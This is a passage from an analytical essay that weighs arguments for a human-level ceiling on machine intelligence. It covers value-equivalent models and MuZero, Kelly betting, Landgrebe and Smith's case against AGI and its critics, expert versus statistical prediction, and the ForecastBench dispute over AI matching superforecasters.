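*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) made this idea precise. An agent rates an action by adding the expected immediate reward to the expected value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same totals for every policy and every way of valuing states that the agent will use.

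Suppose a delivery robot's next move takes it to the north door of a building with a probability of 90% and to the south door with 10%, but its model says 50% for each:

Both doors are worth 5: true value 5, model's value 5
North is worth 5 and south 1: true value 4.6, model's value 3

The model is badly wrong in both cases, but in the first the agent performs as well as it would with a perfect model. The first case is therefore a counterexample to premise 3 if the premise means that any imperfection in a model must reduce performance.

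The more an agent has to do, the fewer errors in its model are harmless. A model of a world with 10 states and 2 actions has 180 probabilities that can vary freely. A result that Grimm and colleagues prove implies that at most 100 remain free if the model must give correct results for two sufficiently different policies and five ways of valuing states. With ten ways of valuing states, none remain free, so the model must be the true one. This fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues that agents competent at a wide range of long tasks must have accurate models.

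Few agents need to be that general, and most have limited memory. In experiments with small models, Grimm and colleagues found that models trained to get the values right led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models had very little capacity.

The most famous program of this kind is DeepMind's MuZero, which by 2020 had reached a superhuman level at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. It learned a model that predicts only rewards, the moves the program will favour and how well the game will go, not what the board will look like.

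*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) later showed that MuZero's model is less reliable than its results suggest. The researchers trained copies of MuZero on three simple games. The models predicted rewards almost perfectly over very short periods, but errors grew over longer ones and were larger for actions that MuZero would rarely take. When the search could explore all actions freely, it failed completely in two of the three games. MuZero normally avoids this because its search favours actions to which its learned policy assigns a high probability, and its model predicts these best.

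In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved that MuZero's usual training objective doesn't always lead to the correct model and values, and proposed a correction. They also found that a model that predicts a single outcome can be enough to get the values right, though well-calibrated probabilistic models still have an advantage.

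Models that predict images can also predict well while the agent using them does poorly. *World-in-World* (2025) reports that realistic-looking predictions don't guarantee success at a task, and that responding correctly to the agent's actions matters more. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), the model with the smallest error one step ahead was the worst of three at reaching distant goals, though the models also differed in how much of the past they took as input. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) found that extra training raised success in 9 of 13 set-ups where the agent could replan, but the clearest gain was only 3 percentage points.

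### Plans that don't depend on the forecast

An agent can also choose plans that work whatever happens. Suppose a traveller has 90 minutes to reach the airport. The drive takes 40 minutes on most days, but two hours on one day in five, and nobody can tell in advance which day it will be. The train always takes 60 minutes, so a traveller who takes it never misses a flight and needs no traffic forecast. Someone who could predict the jams would drive on the other four days and save 20 minutes each time. Being unable to predict them therefore adds an average of 16 minutes per trip. Expert pinball players similarly keep the ball away from the chaotic parts of the table.

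Jia and colleagues found that a robot did better without its model on Metaworld, where the model evaluated plans poorly. They averaged the movements from 30 recorded demonstrations that resembled the current task and had the robot carry out the result. This solved 127 of 168 new tasks, compared with at most 87 when they used the model to choose among the demonstrations. In environments where the model was good, it was better to use the demonstrations as the starting point for a search.

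Alrasheed and colleagues combined the two approaches. A policy trained on demonstrations proposed eight courses of action and the model picked one, which raised the success rate from 65% to 77%. On tasks with new objects or new kinds of movement, the success rate stayed near zero with or without the model, because the policy proposed no good courses of action.

The main drawback of avoiding what one can't predict is that an agent may never discover actions better than the familiar ones. In two of their three games, He and colleagues found that early versions of MuZero's model badly misjudged the stronger policies that MuZero learned later, so planning with the early model could not have found them. The agent had to gain more experience first. Premise 3 is most plausible here, because a wrong model can keep an agent from finding evidence that something better exists. If no safe option is available,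 the agent also suffers the full loss in performance from its uncertainty.

### How small advantages accumulate

Small advantages can build up over many separate decisions, just as errors can build up over a long plan. Suppose a bettor makes a series of even-money bets, where a winning €1 stake earns a €1 profit, and predicts each outcome correctly with probability p. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out the fraction f of their capital that the bettor should stake each time to make that capital grow as fast as possible in the long run.

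A win multiplies the capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The average number of doublings per bet is therefore

G = p × log₂(1 + f) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − f)

This is largest when f = 2p − 1. Then 1 + f equals 2p and 1 − f equals 2(1 − p), which gives

G = 1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) = 1 − H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of a single bet in bits. It is 1 for someone who can only guess, whose capital doesn't grow, and 0 for someone who is always right, whose capital doubles every time. Over 1,000 bets:

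52% correct: stake 4%, G = 0.00115, capital grows by a factor of 2^1.15 ≈ 2.2
55% correct: stake 10%, G = 0.00723, capital grows by a factor of 2^7.23 ≈ 150

The two bettors' Brier scores would be 0.2496 and 0.2475, both barely better than the 0.25 for pure guessing. But the growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of the advantage over guessing, so an advantage 2.5 times as large makes capital grow about 6 times as fast.

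These are typical results, and individual results vary with luck. About a quarter of bettors who are right 52% of the time would end up losing money, compared with about 6% of those who are right 55% of the time.

Kelly's formula also shows what a wrong model costs. If the bettor's stated probabilities are wrong, the growth rate falls by the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the stated ones, measured in bits. Someone who is right 52% of the time but believes it is 55% will stake 10% instead of 4%:

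G = 0.00115 − 0.00261 = −0.00146, so capital shrinks to 2^(−1.46) ≈ 36% of its original size

This bettor has a real advantage over guessing and still loses most of the money through overconfidence.

The calculation assumes that the bets are independent, that there are no fees and that the odds don't move, none of which is true in real markets. If many bets depend on the same event, one mistake can lose them all. A fee of 4% of each stake would wipe out the first bettor's advantage. The odds also move against anyone who bets large amounts or keeps winning. After 10,000 bets at 55%, the formula would turn €1 into more than €10²¹, which is more than anyone could pay out.

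Advantages compound like this only when an agent can reinvest its gains. With a fixed stake of €1, the two bettors would expect to win €40 and €100 over 1,000 bets. Even so, an agent that is wrong nearly half the time can do much better than a rival whose forecasts are only slightly worse.

### Contests and fixed thresholds

The value of being slightly more accurate depends on what counts as success. Suppose two crews estimate the position of a break in an undersea cable. Their errors along the cable are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 5 km for crew A and 8 km for crew B:

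| Rule for success | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Be closer than the other crew | 64% | 36% |
| Be within 0.5 km of the break | 8% | 5% |
| Be within 20 km of the break | Over 99.9% | 98.8% |

In the contest, only relative accuracy matters. Crew A is usually several kilometres out, but it wins nearly two times in three and has about a 93% chance of winning most of a series of 25 contests. These chances would be the same if both crews' errors were a hundred times larger.

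When success depends on a fixed threshold, absolute accuracy matters. Both crews nearly always fail if the threshold is strict and nearly always succeed if it is lenient, so their results hardly differ. *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025) gives an example of a strict threshold. When the errors in a controller's data about its system exceeded a certain size, the controller lost control altogether. If two controllers both had errors above that size, the more accurate one would gain nothing from its greater accuracy.

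Trading, litigation and war are mostly contests, so a machine with a poor model could still outperform people whose models are worse. Success at landing a spacecraft or curing a disease depends more on meeting a fixed standard. If meeting that standard requires a forecast that no available data can support, a machine and a human will both fail, however much better the machine's model is.

Premise 3 is therefore true only for some tasks. Errors in an agent's model limit what it can achieve when it has to commit to a long plan, can't correct its mistakes and has no safe alternative. In other tasks, an agent with an imperfect model can match or nearly match one with a perfect model. Because the effect of accuracy on success varies between tasks, it can't be used to work out a single ceiling for intelligence. Even in the tasks where errors do the most harm, a smaller error per step lets an agent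 plan reliably over more steps, and premise 3 doesn't establish whether machines can have smaller errors than people.

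## The claim that machines cannot model complex systems as humans cope with them

Premise 4 is that the cap on performance lies near human level. Human models have errors too, so this premise needs a reason why machines in particular can't do better. The most developed attempt at one is *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023). Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They argue that nobody will ever build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that is at least as intelligent as people, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. They also argue that no machine will match even a crow's general abilities. They accept that machines can beat people at narrow tasks with fixed rules, such as board games.

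### Seven features of complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as clocks, whose behaviour people can predict from the equations of physics and the rules of logic. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven features that they think make a system complex. Everyday examples are easy to find:

| Feature | Meaning | Example |
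|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | The system gains and loses parts, including new kinds of parts | An economy gains new companies and new kinds of product |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different parts interact in different ways | Each protein in a cell has its own role, whereas planets differ only in mass and motion |
| Force overlay | Several basic physical forces act at once | Gravity pulls on the blood while electrical forces carry nerve signals |
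| Non-ergodicity | Averages over many cases don't show what a single case will do | A gambler goes broke on a bet that pays well on average |
| Drivenness | Outside energy keeps the system from settling down | Warm sea water feeds a hurricane |
| Context-dependence | The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps changing | A passer-by joins a conversation |
| Chaos | Small early differences become large later | The weather |

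In their view, living things have all seven features.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, put the most weight on non-ergodicity. They borrow an example from economics, a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. If every player starts with €100, the results after 100 rounds are:

Average over all players: 100 × 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ €13,150
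Typical player, with 50 wins and 50 losses: 100 × 1.5⁵⁰ × 0.6⁵⁰ ≈ €0.52

A few players win enormous amounts, which raises the average, while nearly everyone else is ruined. But the gamble is a problem only for people who rely on the average. A player who knows the two probabilities can use Kelly's method to stake a quarter of their wealth each round and typically finish with about €186.

Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that this example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regular pattern. Their main concern is that the probabilities change. A machine-learning system's good results in training carry over only if new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings always depart from that distribution. If they are right, good results in training don't guarantee good results on future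 cases. The system may still do well, though, and people who learn from experience have no guarantee either.

### What counts as a good enough model

Landgrebe and Smith don't require models to be perfect. By the definitions Simon quotes in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), a model is "synoptic" if people can use it to build or emulate a system or one of its components. It is "adequate" for a set of requirements if what they build with it meets all of them. An adequate model may contain errors that don't matter for those requirements. For example, a tide table that is ten minutes out is adequate for choosing an afternoon to go sailing, but perhaps not for taking a tall boat under a low bridge.

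Whether anyone can adequately model a complex system depends on what the model is for. The motion of three or more bodies under gravity has no general exact solution and can be chaotic. Yet Simon points out that NASA hit an asteroid 160 metres across, some 11 million kilometres away, and changed its path. He accepts that approximations this good aren't always available, and for the sake of argument he grants that computers can't adequately model some complex systems.

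### The argument from coping

Simon finds two arguments in Landgrebe and Smith's work. He reconstructs the first, which concerns coping, mainly from an article they wrote in 2021:

- Computers can't adequately and synoptically model some complex systems.
- People cope in a world full of such systems.
- If the brain were a computer, people could cope only by adequately and synoptically modelling some of them.
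- So the brain isn't a computer.

The claim implies that people have a way of dealing with the world that no computer program can match. Simon objects that "cope" has two possible meanings. One is doing as well as someone with adequate models of the weather, the stock market and other people. People don't cope in this sense. They pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella because they don't know what the weather will be, they lose their savings on shares, and they offend friends by accident.

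"Cope" could instead mean getting by with rules of thumb that usually work. People do cope in this sense, but computers can follow rules of thumb too, and coping this way doesn't require adequate models. Simon adds that computer models of hurricanes, though flawed, are arguably the best tools people have for coping with them.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that their book contains no such argument, and they agree that the argument fails as Simon states it. They still maintain that people evolved to cope with constantly changing complex systems, and that nobody could engineer a machine to look after young children in a playground or answer a heckler with a witty retort. One can test these claims about particular abilities without settling whether the brain is a computer.

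### The argument from emulation

The book's central argument is about copying the brain. In outline, Landgrebe and Smith reason as follows:

- AGI requires technology at least about as intelligent as people.
- The only way to build it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
- Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
- Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
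- The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
- So AGI is impossible.

The claim that emulation is the only way has drawn the most criticism. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at Smith's university, distinguishes emulating a process, which means carrying it out in the same way, from simulating it, which means getting the same results in any way that works. He says that most AI researchers want only the results, and quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." He also argues that human intelligence varies, so a machine only has to get within the human range.

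Simon makes a similar distinction between copying a particular brain and building another system of the same general type. Meteorologists can't predict exactly which houses a real hurricane will hit, but they can simulate storms that behave as hurricanes generally do. Likewise, it may be impossible to build a copy of someone that would make all the same choices, but a machine could be as intelligent as that person and choose differently. Simon notes that musicians in the 1980s still made music with a drum machine, the SP-1200, even though it couldn't reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer.

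Simon accepts that this doesn't prove a machine can have human-level intelligence. If people coped with the world by means no computer could use, a machine of the same general type might be impossible. The emulation argument therefore needs something like the argument from coping, which Landgrebe and Smith decline to defend.

Even a sympathetic reviewer doubts the next step, that emulating a system requires a model that predicts its behaviour. Saba (2022), reviewing *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, calls the book perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-like AI. But he points out that people can build things they can't model, such as computer programs that change their own behaviour as they run. Language models are another example. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, explain that an automatic procedure, rather than an engineer, produces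 a language model's equations by fitting up to trillions of numbers to samples of text.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that any program running on a computer is still a logic system, even if its output resembles a complex system's. The book also contains a short proof that a computable model can only model a logic system. Simon replies that this confuses what a model is with what it represents. By the same reasoning, a flat map couldn't represent a mountain. He also thinks that some software may have all seven features. For example, a neural network's parameters keep changing during training, and the network can get stuck in one region of possible settings, which makes the process non-ergodic.

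It is also uncertain how chaotic a healthy brain is. Simon says it may instead operate close to the boundary between order and chaos. But there is good evidence that copying a brain would be extremely hard. A reader's review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *Your Book Review* (2023), gives the example of a roundworm with only 302 neurons. Researchers have mapped all the connections between them and still can't model the worm's behaviour. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to copy a human brain, but not for anyone building an intelligent machine another way.

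### Whether the impossibility is mathematical

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish between what is impossible with today's technology, what is impossible under the laws of physics, and what is mathematically impossible. They place AGI mainly in the last category. Their example of a mathematical impossibility is solving the halting problem, which would require a method that can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists.

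Rapaport objects that the book contains no comparable proof about complex systems. Its main evidence is a long review of known types of model, and many of its key sentences refer to "existing" mathematics or "any known type" of model. The failure of known methods shows that the task is impossible in practice today, but it doesn't rule out other methods. Landgrebe and Smith reply in the book that a solution would take discoveries even more far-reaching than calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that this would never happen. "We are not holding our breath," Smith says in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022). Rapaport calls the reference to Feynman and Heisenberg an appeal to authority, and adds that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

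Rapaport also accuses Landgrebe and Smith of demanding a perfect emulation when a partial one might be enough. They deny this, and their definition of an adequate model supports their denial. They argue that nobody knows how to emulate, at any level of exactness, even a parrot looking for food. But that is a claim about present knowledge, so it doesn't answer Rapaport's main objection, that being unable to do something now doesn't make it mathematically impossible.

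In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith respond to an argument from physics. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If he is right, and the brain is such a system, then a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. They give three replies:

- Deutsch's principle is a conjecture that nobody has proved.
- A simulation needs the right equations and an exact starting state, which nobody can obtain for the roughly 10²⁶ particles in a brain and their surroundings.
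- Even an exact simulation of one brain wouldn't be able to predict an open environment.

The second reply gives a convincing reason not to expect particle-by-particle copies of brains. But it is about what people can measure and find out, and Landgrebe and Smith explicitly don't claim that a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once its equations are known. The obstacle is therefore closer to Rapaport's practical impossibility than to the halting problem. The third reply doesn't help them, because a real brain can't fully predict an open environment either. An exact simulation would still be as capable as the person it copied.

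### The prediction about language

The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument and the chapter on why machines will not master human language, and adds a chapter on the status of physics. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, the book calls mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI, so if machines did master language, the book's conclusion would be false by its own standard.

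The main reason for the prediction is that conversations vary too much. If each turn could be any of 1,000 sensible sentences, a conversation of ten turns could go in 10³⁰ ways, and nobody could collect examples of them all. Landgrebe and Smith concluded that no neural network could learn to reply appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. They expected machines to miss puns and to answer urgent cries for help with routine questions. They also gave the example of how long to pause, which Fjelland discusses in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024). The right length differs between a memorial dinner and an argument among Parisian intellectuals, and it can change if the other person looks at their phone.

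The prediction has turned out wrong for written conversation, at least if mastery means replying appropriately. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, explain puns, and usually recognise an emergency when someone describes one, though they still make mistakes, as people do. They didn't need examples of every possible conversation, because they could learn patterns that many conversations share. In 2023, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT's replies were arguably appropriate to whole conversations, although he didn't think it understood them. Rapaport (2026) writes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that by January 2026 some people believed language models had passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Others disagreed, or denied that passing it was a sign of intelligence. The example of the pause concerns spoken conversation, which typed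 replies don't test.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that language models succeed by capturing syntax, the patterns in which symbols follow one another, but not meaning. On this account, a model answers convincingly when a question resembles its training text, but on other questions it may produce "hallucinations", such as journal articles or Swiss valleys that don't exist. They write that machines can at best partially emulate the mind, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather.

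Computers already forecast the weather better than unaided people do, even with partial models, which counts against a ceiling on machine performance near human level. The accuracy of a forecast also doesn't depend on whether the computer understands rain. If mastering language requires consciousness or intentions, then no conversation, however good, could show that a machine has mastered it. The prediction that machines cannot master language would then be impossible to refute, but it would no longer imply any limit on how well they can perform.

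Fjelland accepts that AGI is impossible but rejects the conclusion that machines will never rule the world, partly because of what technology does to the people who use it. Rapaport makes the related point that a machine might fail to understand a pun and still "rule the world".

### The evidence from tests of general ability

Landgrebe and Smith also deny that AI systems' high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for such systems, are evidence of general competence. Some of their examples are strong. When researchers hid one of the wrong answers in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions in training. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

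Their main case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best systems scored close to 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting its results on this test in February 2026, after finding that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which inflates scores. It had also examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the flawed tests rejected working programs, which lowers scores. The audit is therefore a good reason to distrust the exact score, but it doesn't show that the models' real ability was much lower.

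A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen. Leading models solved about 23% of its problems when it came out, compared with over 70% for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems are also longer and harder, so memorisation explains only part of the difference. Even 23% is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can't cope with new situations, because a system that only repeated what it had seen would have solved almost none of these problems.

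Landgrebe and Smith also say that AI-written code has so many errors, and takes so little account of the larger system, that it raises maintenance costs and often causes outages. In a footnote, however, they call language models "very effective and efficient" at programming if people carefully review the output. Software companies also review code written by people. By late 2026, AI agents were regularly completing programming jobs that take an experienced developer a full day. To do this, they had to find their way around unfamiliar code, test changes and correct their own mistakes.

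## How human predictions compare with those of statistical rules and AI systems

Premise 4, that the cap on performance lies near human level, would be more plausible if experts already made nearly the best possible use of what they know. Psychologists began testing whether they do in the mid-20th century, by comparing experts' predictions with those of simple formulas.

### Experts and formulas

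In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared two ways of predicting the same outcomes, such as success in training, breaking parole and recovering from psychosis. Clinical prediction relies on the judgement of a trained person who studies each case, while statistical prediction uses a fixed rule to combine a few facts about the case. In all but one of the studies, the rule did at least as well as the experts.

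In one study described in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), a statistical formula predicted first-year students' grades more accurately than 11 of 14 counsellors. The formula used only school grades and one aptitude test. The counsellors interviewed each student for 45 minutes and also had school grades, several aptitude tests and a personal statement.

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for human judgement. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, which has no term for broken legs. But people also override formulas for reasons that turn out not to matter.

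A later meta-analysis shows how these effects balance out. William Grove and colleagues, in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), compared the two methods across 136 studies of health and behaviour:

Formula clearly better: 63 studies
About equal: 65 studies
Experts clearly better: 8 studies

The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts' experience made little difference. Experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person. Grove and Meehl attributed the eight exceptions to chance and to experts having information that the formulas lacked.

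The formulas don't even have to be good ones. Robyn Dawes showed this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Suppose a university ranks applicants by their grades, a test score and the quality of their previous college. A crude rule measures each in standard deviations from the average and adds them up:

Applicant A: 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0
Applicant B: 0.0 + 1.5 + 0.0 = 1.5

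The rule prefers B. It gives every fact the same weight, whereas a statistician would normally fit the weights to past data. Dawes compared how well each method's predictions correlated with the outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless:

| Prediction | People | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether 861 patients had neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
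| Graduate students' grades at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later staff ratings of 111 graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Fitted weights predicted best with data on 861 patients, but equal weights did better with the smaller groups of students, where fitting captures chance patterns in the sample. Dawes also found that a formula fitted to imitate a person's judgements predicted better than the person did, because it applied the same weights every time. He concluded that people are good at judging which facts matter and whether each raises or lowers the prediction, but poor at combining the facts.

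The crude rule's predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the staff ratings, so they accounted for only 23% of the variation in those ratings. The admissions committee's judgements accounted for 4%. No method predicted the ratings well, but it was possible to do much better than the committee.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Some experts' intuitions are very good. Gary Klein had spent years studying people such as fire commanders, who often sense danger before they can explain why, while Kahneman was known for his work on errors in intuitive judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions:

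- The environment contains stable regularities that a person could learn.
- The expert has had long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

Chess players meet both conditions, and so do experienced nurses who notice that a premature baby is becoming ill. People who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts don't, though they may feel just as confident. Kahneman and Klein added that formulas have the clearest advantage when regularities are weak, because people overlook them or apply them inconsistently, and when outcomes are almost perfectly predictable, because people's attention occasionally lapses.

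A machine that learns from data also needs stable regularities and feedback, but it can get the feedback from millions of past cases instead of a single career.

### Tetlock's experts and the superforecasters

Politics seems to fail both conditions. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the course of the Cold War (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts over nearly two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts were only slightly more accurate than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and less accurate than simple rules such as assuming recent trends would continue. Events they considered impossible or nearly so happened about 15% of the time. The experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they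 forecast about five years ahead.

A second project gave a more favourable picture of human ability. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team of thousands of volunteers, the Good Judgment Project, and tracked their Brier scores. Each year they put the best 2%, whom they called superforecasters, into teams. About 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, so most of their success was not due to luck.

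In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than other participants were 100 days ahead. The questions were equally unpredictable for everyone, so much of the other participants' error was reducible. Superforecasters and the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events, have since become the usual human standards for AI forecasters. Market prices and similar crowd forecasts are a demanding standard. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an October 2026 analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some important areas.

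### How ForecastBench compares people with AI

The quickest way to test an AI forecaster is to ask about events that have already happened, but its training data or a web search may contain the answer. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. If a test includes only questions that are already settled, and one of them is whether a minister will resign before 2030, the minister must have resigned. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) therefore recommends asking about future events and waiting for the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of work by the forecasting site Metaculus, questions earlier claims of AI parity with superforecasters because they relied on past events.

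ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks only about the future. It releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks, half of each type:

- Dataset questions come automatically from databases of things such as share prices, conflicts and sports records. One asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later.
- Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

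Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, describe how the institute measured human performance. In July 2024, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters each received 20 questions from a set of 200. The superforecasters had nine days. About halfway through, they could see each other's forecasts and discuss them, and an average of eight superforecasters answered each question. The researchers used the median forecast of each group:

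| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Best AI (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |

For market questions that were still open, these scores measured the distance from the crowd's latest forecast instead of the real outcome.

Newer AI systems answer different questions, which may be easier or harder. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains how the institute corrects for this with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. For a market question, the difficulty is the market's Brier score, so a forecaster gets credit only for being more accurate than the market. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates the difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered. Suppose Ann scores 0.10 on one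 set of questions and Bill scores 0.15 on another. If Carol answered both sets and scored 0.08 on Ann's and 0.18 on Bill's, then Bill's questions were harder by 0.10. Bill's score is equivalent to 0.05 on Ann's questions, so he is the better forecaster.

This comparison is less certain when it relies on many intermediate forecasters. GPT-4.5, the best model in October 2025, had answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters. Its adjusted score was 0.101 and theirs was 0.081.

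Bastani and colleagues projected that AI would catch up with superforecasters in November 2026. When the institute switched to the Brier index in March, the projected date moved to May 2027. At that point, the superforecasters scored 70.6 on the index and the best AI systems scored 67.9. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that a forecaster would score 70.6 by giving a probability of 70.6% to every event that happens and 29.4% to every event that doesn't.

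The Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity on 16 July 2026, sooner than either date. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model produce the final forecast. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The figures for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 14–16%.

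Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI system with a known developer to do so. AI had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and preliminary results showed AI systems ahead by July 17. The institute cautioned that the evidence supports parity more than an AI lead, and that its comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. Finding no difference also doesn't prove that there is none.

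### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim that AI systems match superforecasters. Its April 2026 paper *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that, on market questions, superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.039 and the best AI about 0.059, an error roughly 50% larger.

The superforecasters have since lost that lead. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) recalculated the scores from ForecastBench's published data and found that the AI had moved ahead on 29 June. By August, the superforecasters' index on market questions had fallen from 80.3 to 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

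The superforecasters' index fell although their forecasts never changed. On the 57 of their market questions that had been settled, their Brier score was 0.0173 better than the market's. To get an adjusted score, ForecastBench adds this difference to the market's average score on all questions, which rose as harder questions came in:

April: 0.0561 − 0.0173 = 0.0388, index 80.3
August: 0.0769 − 0.0173 = 0.0596, index 75.6

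By the same calculation, the best AI in April was 0.0025 worse than the market, and Cassi's newer system was 0.0220 better than the market in August. The change at the top therefore reflects a real improvement in AI scores, not just the rescaling. But the margin between Cassi and the superforecasters is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Cassi's August score also covers only questions settled within about three months, because its system entered in May, whereas some of the superforecasters' questions took far longer to settle.

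Another objection is that AI systems may just copy market prices. ForecastBench shows them the price from ten days before the deadline, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus points out that the superforecasters also saw market prices, and that one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. Copying the displayed price would give an index of about 70.9. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both scored several points higher, so copying that price can't explain either result. Cassi's system could still have looked up a more recent price, but even copying the price on the day of the deadline would give only 72.3.

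The objection is much stronger against other systems. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market price available to them. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found none that were significantly better, though Cassi and the superforecasters each were when tested alone. ForecastBench's basic models, which have no tools, scored 51.5 without market prices, hardly better than predicting 50% every time. With market prices they scored 68.1, which is lower than they would have scored by copying the prices exactly.

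In July, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that ForecastBench compares improving machines with a "frozen" human baseline from 2024. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives, and in the tournament teams did better than individuals. Good Judgment says the 2024 participants worked largely alone. This is only partly right, because they spent about half of the nine days in a group stage, but they could not update their forecasts in the following months. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post made the opposite complaint, that comparing one AI with a crowd's median is unfair to the AI, because the median is usually more accurate than the crowd's members. This complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

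Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they were 100% sure of a rate cut, while the market-implied probability was in the low 90s and the AI's forecast was at times below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but a 90% forecast would have had a Brier score of only 0.01, so one such decision is weak evidence of who forecasts better.

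A new human round would be the fairest way to address the complaint about the frozen baseline, and the institute planned one for autumn 2026. Until there are results, the best evidence about current human forecasters comes from Metaculus, which tests people and machines on the same questions at the same time.

### Professionals and bots on Metaculus

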